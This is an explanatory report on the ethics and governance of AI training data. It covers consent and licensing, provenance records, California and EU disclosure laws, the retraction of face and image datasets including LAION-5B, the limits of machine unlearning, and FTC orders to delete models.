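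Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that someone who chose an open licence did not necessarily have AI in mind, though many such licences cover all media "now known or hereafter devised". A volunteer who answered programming questions in 2010 agreed to let strangers reuse the answers, but was probably thinking of other programmers. Many of these licences also require credit, but developers still have no reliable way to tell which writers contributed to a given answer from a model.

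### Could permission supply the largest models?

Experiments give some reason for optimism that requiring permission does not make models much worse. With equal training budgets, Comma performed about as well as models trained on unlicensed text, and honouring refusals reduced Apertus's performance only slightly.

Open collections are much smaller than the datasets used to train frontier models. Even Qwen3 8B, a small model, was trained on about 18 times as much text as Common Corpus contains. Combining the open collections would not close the gap, because they share many sources. Xu and colleagues accept that fully open models still perform worse than those whose developers publish only the finished model. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the need for permission, because developers of open models also tend to have less money and computing power.

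Developers can buy some of the permission they lack. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the training text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. That is far too much for a university but not for the richest AI companies. A publisher can also license a million articles in one contract, so developers could get copyright permission much faster than Sony's method allows.

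Consent from data subjects cannot scale the way licensing from publishers can, because a publisher cannot consent on behalf of the people in its articles. The realistic choice is to collect less data about those people. Developers could pay for pictures of people where a model needs them, and leave out family photographs and patients' messages. Xiang told AIhub that she hopes researchers will learn to train on smaller datasets while others make ethical collection cheaper, so that the two efforts might "meet in the middle".

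A model trained only on data given with permission may handle questions about family life or illness less well, and patients may suffer for it. That is a good reason to pay some patients and families to contribute, as Sony paid its participants. A few thousand willing people cannot replace the whole web, but they can supply material it lacks, such as honest labels and answers to questions that nobody thought to post about.

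## What should be recorded about where data came from?

Sony can honour a request to withdraw from FHIBE because it knows who is in each picture and keeps the form that person signed. Curators of scraped datasets usually have no such records. Provenance is the record of where data came from, on what terms curators obtained it and what anyone has done to it since. Without a good record, nobody can check a claim of consent, follow a licence or find the pictures that someone wants removed, though having one does not make a dataset fair. California and the European Union now require AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Several large developers have done so, but the summaries are too general for people to find out whether a model was trained on their work or pictures.

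### What a useful record contains

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, list what developers need to know about data before they use it. Their list includes its sources and dates, the uses its creators allow, any private information in it and a log of who has edited the record. A careful curator who came across Marta's birthday photograph in 2021 might have written this:

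| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Addresses of the web page and the image file; Marta's username; a hash of the image |
| Dates | Posted 9 May 2019; collected 3 March 2021 |
| Terms at the time | Creative Commons licence that requires credit; saved copies of the site's terms and robots.txt file |
| Basis for use | Marta's licence for the copyright; none yet for the personal data of her father and son |
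| Consent and its limits | Nobody has asked the father, the son or the son's guardian |
| Changes | Location removed; faces blurred with version 2 of the detector |
| Known harms | Shows a child and a man's disability; caption gives both names |
| Contact | An address that reaches someone who can remove the picture |

The basis for use is the curator's reason for thinking the use is allowed, such as a licence, a contract or a legal exception. The curator has to save the terms, not just link to them, because websites change them. The hash matters because the owner of a web address can put a different image there, as Lee and colleagues point out.

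When an answer is missing, the curator should write "unknown", because a blank could mean either that there are no restrictions or that nobody looked.

Filling in the form can also change what the curator does. A curator who has to record that nobody asked a six-year-old's guardian for consent may decide to leave the child's picture out.

A curator can describe some facts once for a whole dataset, but sources, licences and consent vary from picture to picture. Recording them for each picture takes little storage. At 200 bytes per picture, enough for a page address and a date, the records would add about 2.6 terabytes to CommonPool's 12.8 billion entries. The pictures themselves would fill about 380 terabytes even at 30 kilobytes each. Finding out what each licence covers and whom to ask for consent takes much more work.

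### How a photograph loses its history

Most curators get their data from someone else, so a record is useful only if each curator passes it on. Suppose Marta's picture goes through five more curators. Her page shows her username, the licence, the date and a button for messaging her. It doesn't show whether her father agreed to the picture being posted, and no later curator can find out from the record, because Marta never wrote it down.

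| Step | What disappears | What would have kept it |
|---|---|---|
| A crawler saves Marta's page | The site's terms, which are on another page | Saving the terms with each visit |
| A curator makes an index of image addresses and captions | The page address, date, licence and username | Copying them from the crawl into extra columns |
| A research team selects pictures of older people and shrinks them | The copyright notice inside the image file and the picture's number in the index | Copying the notice first and keeping the old number |
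| Another team replaces the captions with labels such as "disabled" | Marta's caption, and the fact that software guessed the label | Marking each label with its origin |
| A company trains a model | Which pictures it used | Saving a list of the files in each training run |

Most of the record is lost when curators build the index, and they could avoid this. CommonPool's curators left out page addresses that were in the archive they worked from, so anyone who wants to know the terms Marta set for her picture would now have to search the archive for pages that contain it.

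The relabelling does a different kind of damage by making a guess look like a fact. A later user who sees "disabled" cannot tell whether Marta's father described himself that way or software inferred it from the wheelchair. Hutiri and Hoag, by contrast, list in FHIBE's documentation which labels came from the people pictured, which from annotators and which from the camera. They also say they took details such as age and pronouns at face value because nobody could verify them.

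Losing some of this information protects the family. Removing the caption separates the names from the faces, and shrinking the picture may also delete the coordinates of the house.

Suppose Marta's father asks the company whether it trained on his picture. Its staff would have to follow the links back from the training run to Marta's page, and one broken link would stop them. If each of the five steps kept a working link for 90% of pictures, independently of the other steps, the company could trace only 59% of pictures all the way back. At 80% per step, it could trace 33%.

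### Datasheets, data cards and signed credentials

Researchers have proposed several standard formats for these records:

| Format | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Written answers about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, uses and upkeep | Long, and hard for software to search |
| Data statement | Who wrote or spoke the language in a dataset, and who labelled it | Designed for language data |
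| Data card | A structured summary for readers with different levels of expertise | Leaves out detail |
| Croissant file | Licence, files and structure, in a form that software can read | Can pass on a wrong licence as easily as a right one |
| Content credential | The origin and edits of one image, recording or document | Does not describe a whole dataset |

Curators write datasheets, data statements and data cards mainly for people to read. Hutiri and Hoag's datasheet for FHIBE answers dozens of questions, including whether anyone could identify the people in the dataset. They say they cannot guarantee anonymity.

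Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, describes a dataset in standard fields. A program can then search thousands of datasets for those that allow commercial use, or load the files without anyone writing new code for each dataset.

Content credentials are different because they use a digital signature. A coalition that includes Adobe and Microsoft, known as C2PA, designed the standard. In simplified form it works like this:

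1. A camera or editing program computes a hash of the picture. Unlike the fingerprints that curators use to find abuse images, this hash changes completely if anyone alters the file.
2. The program puts the hash into a statement about the picture's origin and signs the statement with a secret key.
3. Anyone can later recompute the hash and check the signature with a matching public key. If someone has changed the picture or the statement, the check fails.
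4. A program that edits the picture can add a signed statement of its own, which builds up a history.

The check establishes who made the statement and that nobody has altered it, but not that the statement is true. If someone photographs a print of Marta's picture, the camera can accurately sign the result as a new photograph. A signature from Marta's phone also wouldn't show whether her father had agreed to anything. Longpre and colleagues describe the embedded information as hard to remove, but a website that converts pictures to another format may discard everything stored with them.

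Longpre and colleagues compared these tools and found that each has weaknesses. Content credentials let people verify an item's source, but people cannot easily search them or add facts such as privacy risks. Datasheets and similar documents can cover almost anything, but they are less accurate. Common Crawl's archive is accurate and enormous but contains little beyond addresses, times and the pages themselves. The documentation on Hugging Face covers a vast number of datasets, but it is uneven and often wrong because it is loosely crowdsourced.

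They want a common standard that combines the tools, so that software could work out the terms of a merged dataset from the terms of its parts. For example, if one part allows any use and another forbids commercial use, the software would mark the merged dataset as non-commercial.

### How often records are missing or wrong

*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (Chen, Yoshida and Takada, 2023) found in preliminary surveys that most datasets lacked a licence. The paper then examined 42 datasets used in 311 software projects and concluded that developers who relied on public datasets risked unknowingly breaking licences.

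The best-known figures come from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and AI researchers that Longpre helped to lead. In 2023 it audited more than 1,800 text datasets by tracing them to their original sources. It reported that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets and got licences wrong at rates above 50%. A wrong licence can do more damage than a missing one, because a careful developer may stop and ask when no licence is listed but will probably go ahead if the listed licence is permissive.

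These figures describe hosting sites in 2023, and curators or the sites may have corrected many of the labels since. They cover datasets made specially for training language models, not web pages in general. Better records were available for many of the datasets, but finding them took expert human labour. Longpre and colleagues say this is why the initiative covers so few.

More recent evidence mostly concerns what companies say about their own products. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines vendors' answers to questions from public bodies, including questions about how they trained their systems. One company that sells software for detecting objects on city streets received the lowest of three scores for replying that it had collected its data "legally and exceeding industry best-practice standards", without naming a source. A company that sells writing software received the highest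 score for explaining that it trained on text from users with free accounts, after removing identifying details. That answer is clear, but it does not show that those users had agreed.

### What California and the European Union require

Both laws require a public summary, not a list of every item:

| | California's AB 2013 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
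| In force | 1 January 2026, covering releases since 2022 | 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| Format | Any format, on the developer's website | The European Commission's template |
| Enforcement | Probably through the state's unfair competition law | The EU's AI Office, since 2 August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

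California's AB 2013 lists 12 topics that AI developers must cover when they disclose their training data. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), developers must give the sources or owners of their datasets, roughly how much data they contain, and when it was collected. They must also say whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems but has no exemption for small companies.

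The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a six-page form in which developers describe the public and private datasets they used, the data they scraped or took from users, and any synthetic data. They explain how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. Maynard, who compiled the summaries into a dataset, notes in *EU AI Act training transparency* that developers report sizes only in broad bands.

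The form requires less detail about licensed data, as Slaughter and May's *Just in time* explains. This makes some sense for copyright, since the owner has already agreed, but much less for the people in the data. A developer that bought a company's staff emails, as Google did with Spirit Airlines', would presumably have to disclose less about those emails than about public web pages.

### What developers have published

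For most of the first year, the largest developers published very little under the European rules. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only brief descriptions of the training data, far less detailed than the template requires. The AI Office could not yet impose fines, and Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggested that companies were taking advantage of the delay.

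Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They did find four from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft that did not claim to be the official summary. They graded all five against 242 questions, awarding a full mark, half a mark or nothing for each and giving more weight to the important ones:

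| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss public institutions) | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik (SpeakLeash, Poland) | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft's document answered a question about its data by stating that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues found this answer neither relevant nor clear.

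A high grade means that a developer filled in the form well, not that anyone checked the answers against the training data. Bria AI scored well partly because it said it had used only licensed data, so it had few questions to answer. Records can also be incomplete when a model is built from an earlier one, as SmolLM3 and Bielik were. Blankvoort and colleagues could find no details of the earlier model in SmolLM3's summary, and no summary at all from Mistral, whose model Bielik extends.

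Developers had published more summaries by the time enforcement began in August. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* counted 39, now including some from Google, Anthropic and Mistral. Maynard's count, apparently made earlier, had only 11 models from seven developers and listed Anthropic and Mistral as absent. The lab, where two of the three graders work, found some of the 39 summaries almost by accident, although the rules require developers to publish a summary alongside the model. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists models from IBM, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic for which it found no summary. Since summaries are so hard to find, some of these models may have one.

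Disclosures under California's law are broader. Popular AI reports that OpenAI groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says it began collecting around 2018. xAI also names general categories, such as public internet data. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on a particular drawing may find a type of source and a range of dates to investigate, but no way to look up the drawing.

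### Are the sources a trade secret?

xAI sued California at the end of December 2025, calling AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague to follow. It says that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect for their own models.

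California replies that the law requires only a general, factual description of a product, which helps people compare AI systems and understand their biases. Its lawyers say that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that xAI's property claim failed at this stage because it was too abstract. The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard arguments on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The duty to publish therefore remains in force, and no court has made a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional.

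xAI has a reasonable point about detailed lists. If a developer discovers that an obscure archive makes its model much better at chemistry, a rival could buy the same archive without paying for the experiments that revealed its value. But it is hard to see what a rival could learn from the phrase "public internet data". Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes the law as modest on its face. The same modesty weakens California's case for the law's benefits, because a summary vague enough to be harmless to xAI is not much use to the illustrator either.

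In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest approaching this conflict by matching each purpose of disclosure with the least information that would achieve it. A general summary, if true, is enough for someone who wants to avoid AI trained on personal data. Someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on their own face needs "membership access", the paper's term for a yes or no answer about a particular item. No current policy requires this. An auditor judging whether the data represents the population fairly needs a large random sample.

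Membership access would protect trade secrets better than a published list, since each answer reveals only one item. A rival could still learn a lot by asking about thousands of archives, so a developer would need to limit questions to people who own the work or appear in it. If a dispute requires more information, confidential inspection is possible. Shen and colleagues mention a US court that allowed data owners to inspect a developer's training data for unauthorised material.

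### Records that are late, unread or false

Curators often document a dataset after finishing it, when they may have forgotten why they made certain choices and have reason to make those choices look good. A purpose statement written before collection records their intentions but not what happened afterwards. Software can record the date, web address and terms of use at each download, and each filter as someone applies it, so the record doesn't depend on memory.

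Late documentation is better than none. Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent wrote a datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of online books, years after other researchers released it, and found thousands of duplicates and probable breaches of copyright. Outsiders can find such problems by examining the files, but they can't find out what a contributor was told years earlier if nobody kept the consent form.

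Many records probably go unread. Shen and colleagues compare training data summaries with the disclosure forms for American home loans, which can number up to 50, overwhelm borrowers and do little to stop predatory lending. Future practitioners may not learn to check records. Giancotti, Santucci and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education*, examined 36 American programmes and found that 29 advertised some teaching on ethics but only eight advertised any on how data comes about or what its limits are, though others may teach it without advertising it.

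A record can be useful even if few people read it. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that transparency laws can weaken large companies' control over information about their systems. Shen and colleagues expect journalists, academics and charities to do most of the reading for the public. Software can also enforce the restrictions in a machine-readable record, for example by blocking a commercial training run that includes non-commercial data.

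False records are a harder problem. Food labelling, which inspired many proposals for AI, is a discouraging example. Shen and colleagues report that when American regulators sampled products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, and that the regulators later gave up random checks. Summaries of AI training data are harder to test than food labels. A model may have trained on a text without repeating it, and researchers have shown that language models can produce a passage word for word without having seen it in training. Questioning a model therefore cannot reliably show whether a summary is true.

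Honest disclosure can also be expensive, because a developer that admits to using copyrighted books may be sued, while California's penalty for an incomplete summary is small. Longpre and colleagues suggest giving some legal protection to companies that disclose. If that protection covered the original misuse, writers and data subjects would lose their own claims. It would be fairer to reduce penalties for developers that disclose promptly and accurately, and increase them for those that conceal.

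An independent inspector could compare the summary with the saved list of training files, then trace a random sample of entries to their sources. This would catch careless errors and many deliberate ones. It would not catch a company that kept a second, secret list, so regulators would also need to protect employees who report one. It would also miss some lies by people who supplied the data, such as those who sent Sony other people's photographs with signed consent forms.

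### When the record itself exposes people

The record for Marta's photograph contains her username, the address of her page and a note that her father is disabled. Publishing the address would let people check the site's terms, but it would also let a stranger who sees the blurred face find the unblurred one and everything else Marta has posted.

Sony dealt with this by storing names, email addresses and consent forms securely, apart from the images, and not releasing them, as Hutiri and Hoag explain. The public files use different numbers from those Sony and its vendors use internally, and they report disability only as a total for the whole dataset. Curators of scraped data could also divide their records, publishing the dates, licences, filters and general type of source, but showing page addresses and names only to inspectors and the people concerned.

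Dividing the record makes it harder for outsiders to audit. The researchers who found passports and résumés in CommonPool did not need anyone's permission to look, but a curator who controls access to the sensitive half could turn away critics. An independent body should decide who may see that half. Replacing each page address with a hash would not hide whether a dataset includes Marta's page, because anyone who suspects it does could hash the page's address and look for a match.

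Even a yes or no answer about whether someone's posts are in a dataset can reveal too much. If the dataset contains only posts by people with muscle diseases, anyone who learns that it includes a particular man's posts can infer that he is probably ill. A curator should give that answer only to him or to someone he has authorised, and should delete the proof of identity after checking it.

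## Can data be taken back once it has been copied or used for training?

A curator can delete a photograph from its own dataset in minutes, but it usually can't make other people delete their copies. The surest way to remove the photograph's influence from a trained model is to retrain the model without it, which developers rarely want to pay for.

Suppose Marta's father learns that an image dataset contains the birthday photograph and asks the curator to take it out. By then the photograph may be in four kinds of place:

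| Where the photograph is | What can be done | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The curator's copy | The curator deletes it, so new users don't receive it | Very little, if the curator can find it |
| Other people's copies | The curator asks them to delete it | The curator may not know who they are and can seldom check |
| Derivative datasets | The curator of each one deletes it | Nobody has a full list of derivatives |
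| Trained models | The developer retrains the model, tries to make it forget, or deletes it | Retraining is expensive, and forgetting is hard to prove |

Sony can at least write to everyone who has registered to use FHIBE, but curators who allow anonymous downloads have no way to contact their users.

### What happened after two datasets were retracted

Retraction is the withdrawal of a whole dataset by its curators. The most detailed evidence on its effects is now several years old. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, followed three datasets used to develop face and person recognition:

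- Labeled Faces in the Wild, released in 2007, contains faces from Yahoo News articles.
- MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft researchers released in 2016, has about 10 million images of "celebrities", many of whom were fairly ordinary people.
- DukeMTMC, also from 2016, is video of people on Duke University's campus, for testing software that follows people from one camera to the next.

Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace investigated the second and third of these datasets. They found that nobody had asked the people in them for consent and that companies tied to mass surveillance were using them. The curators took both datasets offline in April 2019.

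Peng and colleagues collected papers that cited the three datasets or their derivatives and drew a sample of 946. One of them read each paper and recorded which dataset it used, if any. For the two retracted datasets, the sample covered a fifth of the papers. This is what they found for 2020, the year after the retractions:

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
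| Of the original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| Of a derivative dataset | 17 | 72 |
| Of a model already trained on it | 26 | 0 |
| Derivatives still offering the original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories still offering trained models | 20 | 0 |

Scaled up to all the papers, this comes to roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in one year. These totals are probably too low, because the researchers could not find every derivative or paper.

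The figures don't show that researchers knowingly ignored the retractions, since some of the 2020 papers may have begun before April 2019 or already been under review. It's also unknown how much more use there would have been without the retractions. But taking down the original DukeMTMC did little about its derivatives. Hardly anyone in the sample was still using the original, and Peng and colleagues could no longer find a copy of it, yet one derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, accounted for 63 of the 73 uses. It contains pictures of individual people cropped from the video, which its makers could probably produce automatically.

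Peng and colleagues identified 41 derivatives of the three datasets: 35 datasets and six types of trained model. Twenty-one of these made a new application possible. One added face masks to the pictures in Labeled Faces in the Wild, which helps software recognise people who may have wanted to cover their faces. Seven added labels, including gender, race and "attractiveness". A derivative can therefore expose people in ways the original did not, and the original curator cannot delete its copies of their pictures.

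### Why people kept using the data

One reason was that the retractions were unclear. Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper for breaking the university's ethics rules by filming outdoors and releasing the data without protections, but the dataset's own website just disappeared. Neither team publicly asked researchers to stop using the data, whereas the curators of Tiny Images asked them to stop and to delete their copies.

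The licences didn't help much either. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and banned redistribution, but it disappeared from public view when the website did. Of 21 code repositories offering models trained on the dataset, three repeated the non-commercial restriction, nine had licences that allow commercial use, and nine had no licence. It was also unclear whether restrictions on data apply to models trained on it. One developer wrote in an online discussion that more or less everyone assumed they did not, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Peng and colleagues treat such posts as anecdotes, not as a measure of how common commercial use is. Labeled Faces in the Wild had no licence, and its curators did not warn against relying on it for commercial products until 2019.

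Poor record-keeping made the problem worse. None of the 38 datasets in the analysis had a permanent identifier like those journals give articles. In 42 of 446 papers, Peng and colleagues could not tell which version of a dataset had been used, often because the paper's authors had confused a dataset with its derivatives. A curator who wanted to warn every user would have had to trace them through the same unclear records. Arvind Narayanan adds, in Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, that curators had retracted prominent datasets with no way to notify the people who had downloaded them.

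### The same problems in 2025 and 2026

No later study seems to have repeated this count, but recent cases look similar. In 2019 a retired engineer gathered more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces from websites, labelled half of them autistic and posted them on Kaggle. By May 2022 Kaggle had removed the dataset for breaking its terms, according to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*. The engineer then put the files on Google Drive, and two other Kaggle users posted what appear to be copies. The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cite some version of the dataset.

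In late 2025 the publisher Springer Nature began retracting 38 of its publications that had used the photographs, citing doubts about their reliability and the lack of consent. It also contacted other publishers. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* reports that the engineering association IEEE issued warnings on 25 more articles, while several papers elsewhere were not retracted. Publishers have more power over researchers than a curator does, because researchers want to publish. But retracting a paper doesn't delete the children's photographs from anyone's computer, and Springer Nature acted more than three years after Kaggle did.

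The second case involved a dataset of pictures of people who had supposedly had strokes. Adrian Barnett, a statistician, told Kaggle that the dataset was scientific nonsense, but Kaggle left it up. He then traced four of the pictures to a Canadian dental journal. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that Kaggle took the dataset down in 2026 after the journal complained about copyright. Several of the pictures appear to show a girl who had agreed to appear in the journal. Her pictures were removed because the journal objected, so someone whose picture belongs to an indifferent stranger can't count on the same help.

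Kaggle replaced the page with an error message that gave no explanation. The company says it tells uploaders why their dataset was removed, but it did not answer when Retraction Watch asked how it informs users.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION made a much more serious attempt to repair a dataset. On 19 December 2023, the day David Thiel published his findings about child abuse images in LAION-5B, it took down the dataset and all the derivatives it could reach, and urged anyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. LAION complains that it heard about the report from a journalist only a day earlier (LAION, 2024). It wants researchers to follow the computer security practice of warning an organisation about a flaw first, so that it can fix the problem before others exploit it.

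LAION searched for the suspect images without viewing them, because viewing them could be illegal. Two child protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, gave it about 16 million hashes of known images and links. LAION compared these, and others from Thiel, with hashes it had already computed for its own dataset, and removed 2,236 matching links. It calls this an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the figure can't include images that nobody had catalogued. LAION also removed links to pictures of children that Human Rights Watch had reported as private, and about 65 million other entries that its software rated as very likely explicit and whose text contained suspicious words.

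On 30 August 2024 it released the result as Re-LAION-5B. Users now have to state their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading it.

Owners of old copies could clean them too. Publishing a list of the abuse links would have given offenders a directory, so LAION suggested that owners compare the old dataset with the new one and delete every entry missing from the new one. Only about one in 29,000 of the missing entries is an abuse link, so the comparison doesn't reveal which ones they are. This method works only if owners hear about it and choose to use it.

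Many copies and derivatives were outside LAION's control. One derivative of LAION-5B, a selection of pictures that software rated as attractive, is widely used to train image generators, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). Developers have become wary of saying what they train on, so it is hard to tell how much current generators depend on LAION's data.

Models trained on the old dataset also stayed in circulation. Thiel praised LAION's work and said the next step was to withdraw "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company Runway removed one of them, an old version of Stable Diffusion, from Hugging Face the same week, calling this a planned retirement of unmaintained software. People who had already downloaded the model could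 keep using it.

### Deleting a link or deleting the picture

LAION-5B, like CommonPool, is a list of links and captions. LAION's *Questions, answered* explains that the organisation discarded the photographs after analysing them. There are therefore two ways to withdraw Marta's photograph, both partial.

If the curator deletes the link, the photograph stays on the photo-sharing site, where another crawler can collect it. Anyone with an older list still has the link. If Marta deletes the photograph from the site, the link stops working, but anyone who already downloaded the photograph, and any website that copied it, still has it.

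Researchers call dead links "link rot" and see them as a defect. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that they make it impossible to reproduce LAION-5B in full. Link rot is one of the few things that help Marta's father, but he can't cause it himself because he controls neither Marta's account nor the curator's list.

### Opting out of a dataset you have never heard of

An opt-out after release helps only people who know they are in the dataset. To find the photograph with LAION's search tool, Marta's father would have had to know LAION existed, then guess which words would bring up one picture among billions.

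Suppose 10,000 people in a dataset would want to leave it. If 2% of them hear about the dataset, a quarter of those search it, and half of the searchers find their picture, the curator will receive 25 requests. The other 9,975 would also want to leave, so their silence doesn't show that they are happy to stay.

Human Rights Watch searched on behalf of children who could not have done so themselves, and reported 399 links to their pictures. LAION judged that only some of the pictures contained private information but removed every matching link. A curator who takes opt-outs seriously could pay for more searches like this, or remove whole categories, such as children's pictures, without waiting for a request.

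### Can a model forget?

A trained image generator often has billions of numerical settings, each shaped by many pictures. It has no folder of photographs from which someone could delete Marta's.

The most dependable remedy is to delete the photograph from the training data and train a new model from scratch. The new model can't have learned from the photograph unless the data contained another copy. But the developer has to pay the full cost of training again, whether it is removing one picture or a million. Even then, people aren't completely protected. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) cites research showing that details of the original data can be exposed even after a developer retrains on an edited version. Someone with both models might, for example, find these details by comparing how the models behave.

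Machine unlearning methods modify the finished model, which takes less computation than retraining it from scratch. A typical method trains the model a little further to make it less likely to produce the unwanted material, while also giving it other examples so that it keeps its general abilities.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's output. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a person's illness may still contain what it learned about it. Suppression may be enough for a publisher who objects only to a chatbot reprinting its articles, but it is much less reassuring to someone who wants the information removed.

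Researchers often test unlearning by teaching a language model facts about invented authors, applying a method and then questioning the model about them. If the model can't answer, the method seems to have worked. Recent research gives several reasons to doubt this:

- **Different questions.** *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that success on a fixed set of questions says little about other ways of reaching the information. A fact that seems forgotten in one language may still be recoverable in another.
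- **The model's internal state.** Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, looked at the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Simple statistical methods could still extract information about the "forgotten" data from them. The more of it remained, the more vulnerable the model tended to be to known attacks that reconstruct data.
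- **Further training.** *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which researchers trained an unlearned model on related material, or on part of what it was meant to forget, and the rest came back.

Tests can prove that a model still holds information, but not that the information is gone. How much this matters depends on who has the model, because reading its internal numbers or training it further generally requires a copy or special access. A company that keeps its chatbot on its own servers can therefore offer people some protection by suppressing information. If it publishes the model, as the makers of Stable Diffusion did, anyone can download it and try all these techniques. In either case, the company should say which tests it ran, and should not tell Marta's father that it has deleted his data from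 the model.

### Orders to delete a model

Deleting the whole model avoids having to prove that it no longer retains particular data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, first required this in a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

The FTC alleged that Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app called Ever, told users it would apply face recognition only if they switched it on, when for most of them it was on by default and they could not switch it off. Everalbum also took millions of faces from users' photographs, combined them with public datasets and used some of the resulting data to develop face recognition for business customers. It kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

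The settlement, announced in January 2021, required Everalbum to delete those photographs, the facial measurements of everyone who had not expressly agreed, and any face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. Mintz reports that the settlement covered models built even partly from the data and gave the company 90 days to delete them.

The FTC may now be less willing to order deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photographs to the AI company Clarifai in 2014, breaching its privacy policy. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that the settlement required no deletion, and that one commissioner said people saw deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures".

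Clarifai deleted the data even though the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company certified to the FTC that it had deleted the 3 million photographs, nearly 12 years after obtaining them, and told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted the models trained on them. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models there were or how long they had been in use.

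Deleting a specialised model is a fair remedy when a company built it largely from data it obtained by deceiving people. Destroying a general-purpose model because one of its billions of training pictures shows Marta's father would be disproportionate. The developer of such a model could instead keep a list of items to remove and exclude them the next time it trains from scratch. It should also give a date for that training, because the promise means little if each new version only continues training the previous one, as Apertus 1.5 did.

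### When retraction protects the curator

Retracting a dataset can do harm by ending outside scrutiny. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe could audit LAION-400M in 2021 because its curators had published it. If a curator responds to an audit by withdrawing the dataset, other researchers can't check the findings or look for further problems, while models trained on the data stay in use. Prabhu and Birhane criticised ImageNet's curators but gave them credit for letting outsiders examine the dataset, which isn't possible with the secret datasets of other organisations. Curators may also conclude that it is safer never to publish.

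A journal retracted a paper based on the stroke pictures, for example, partly because the dataset "can no longer be verified through its original source". Anyone who wants to find out what is wrong with another model trained on the same pictures now has to find an unofficial copy.

This is a good reason to preserve datasets, but not to leave them open to everyone. Luccioni and colleagues propose that curators keep a retired dataset in restricted storage, with published rules on who may see it and why. Auditors, historians and courts could still examine it. Abuse images need stricter treatment, and LAION's work with hashes shows that people can do some checks without seeing the images. Restricted storage also doesn't give Marta's father what he asked for, since his face would still be in the archive. The curator can delete his picture on request, record the deletion, and still let auditors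 examine the rest.

### A procedure for retiring a dataset

Luccioni and colleagues want curators to publish a report whenever they retire a dataset. It would have six parts:

1. **Reasons.** Why the dataset is being retired, and whom it could harm.
2. **Plan.** How access will end, how users will hear about it and which derivatives have the same problem.
3. **Appeals.** How someone can challenge the decision, and who will answer.
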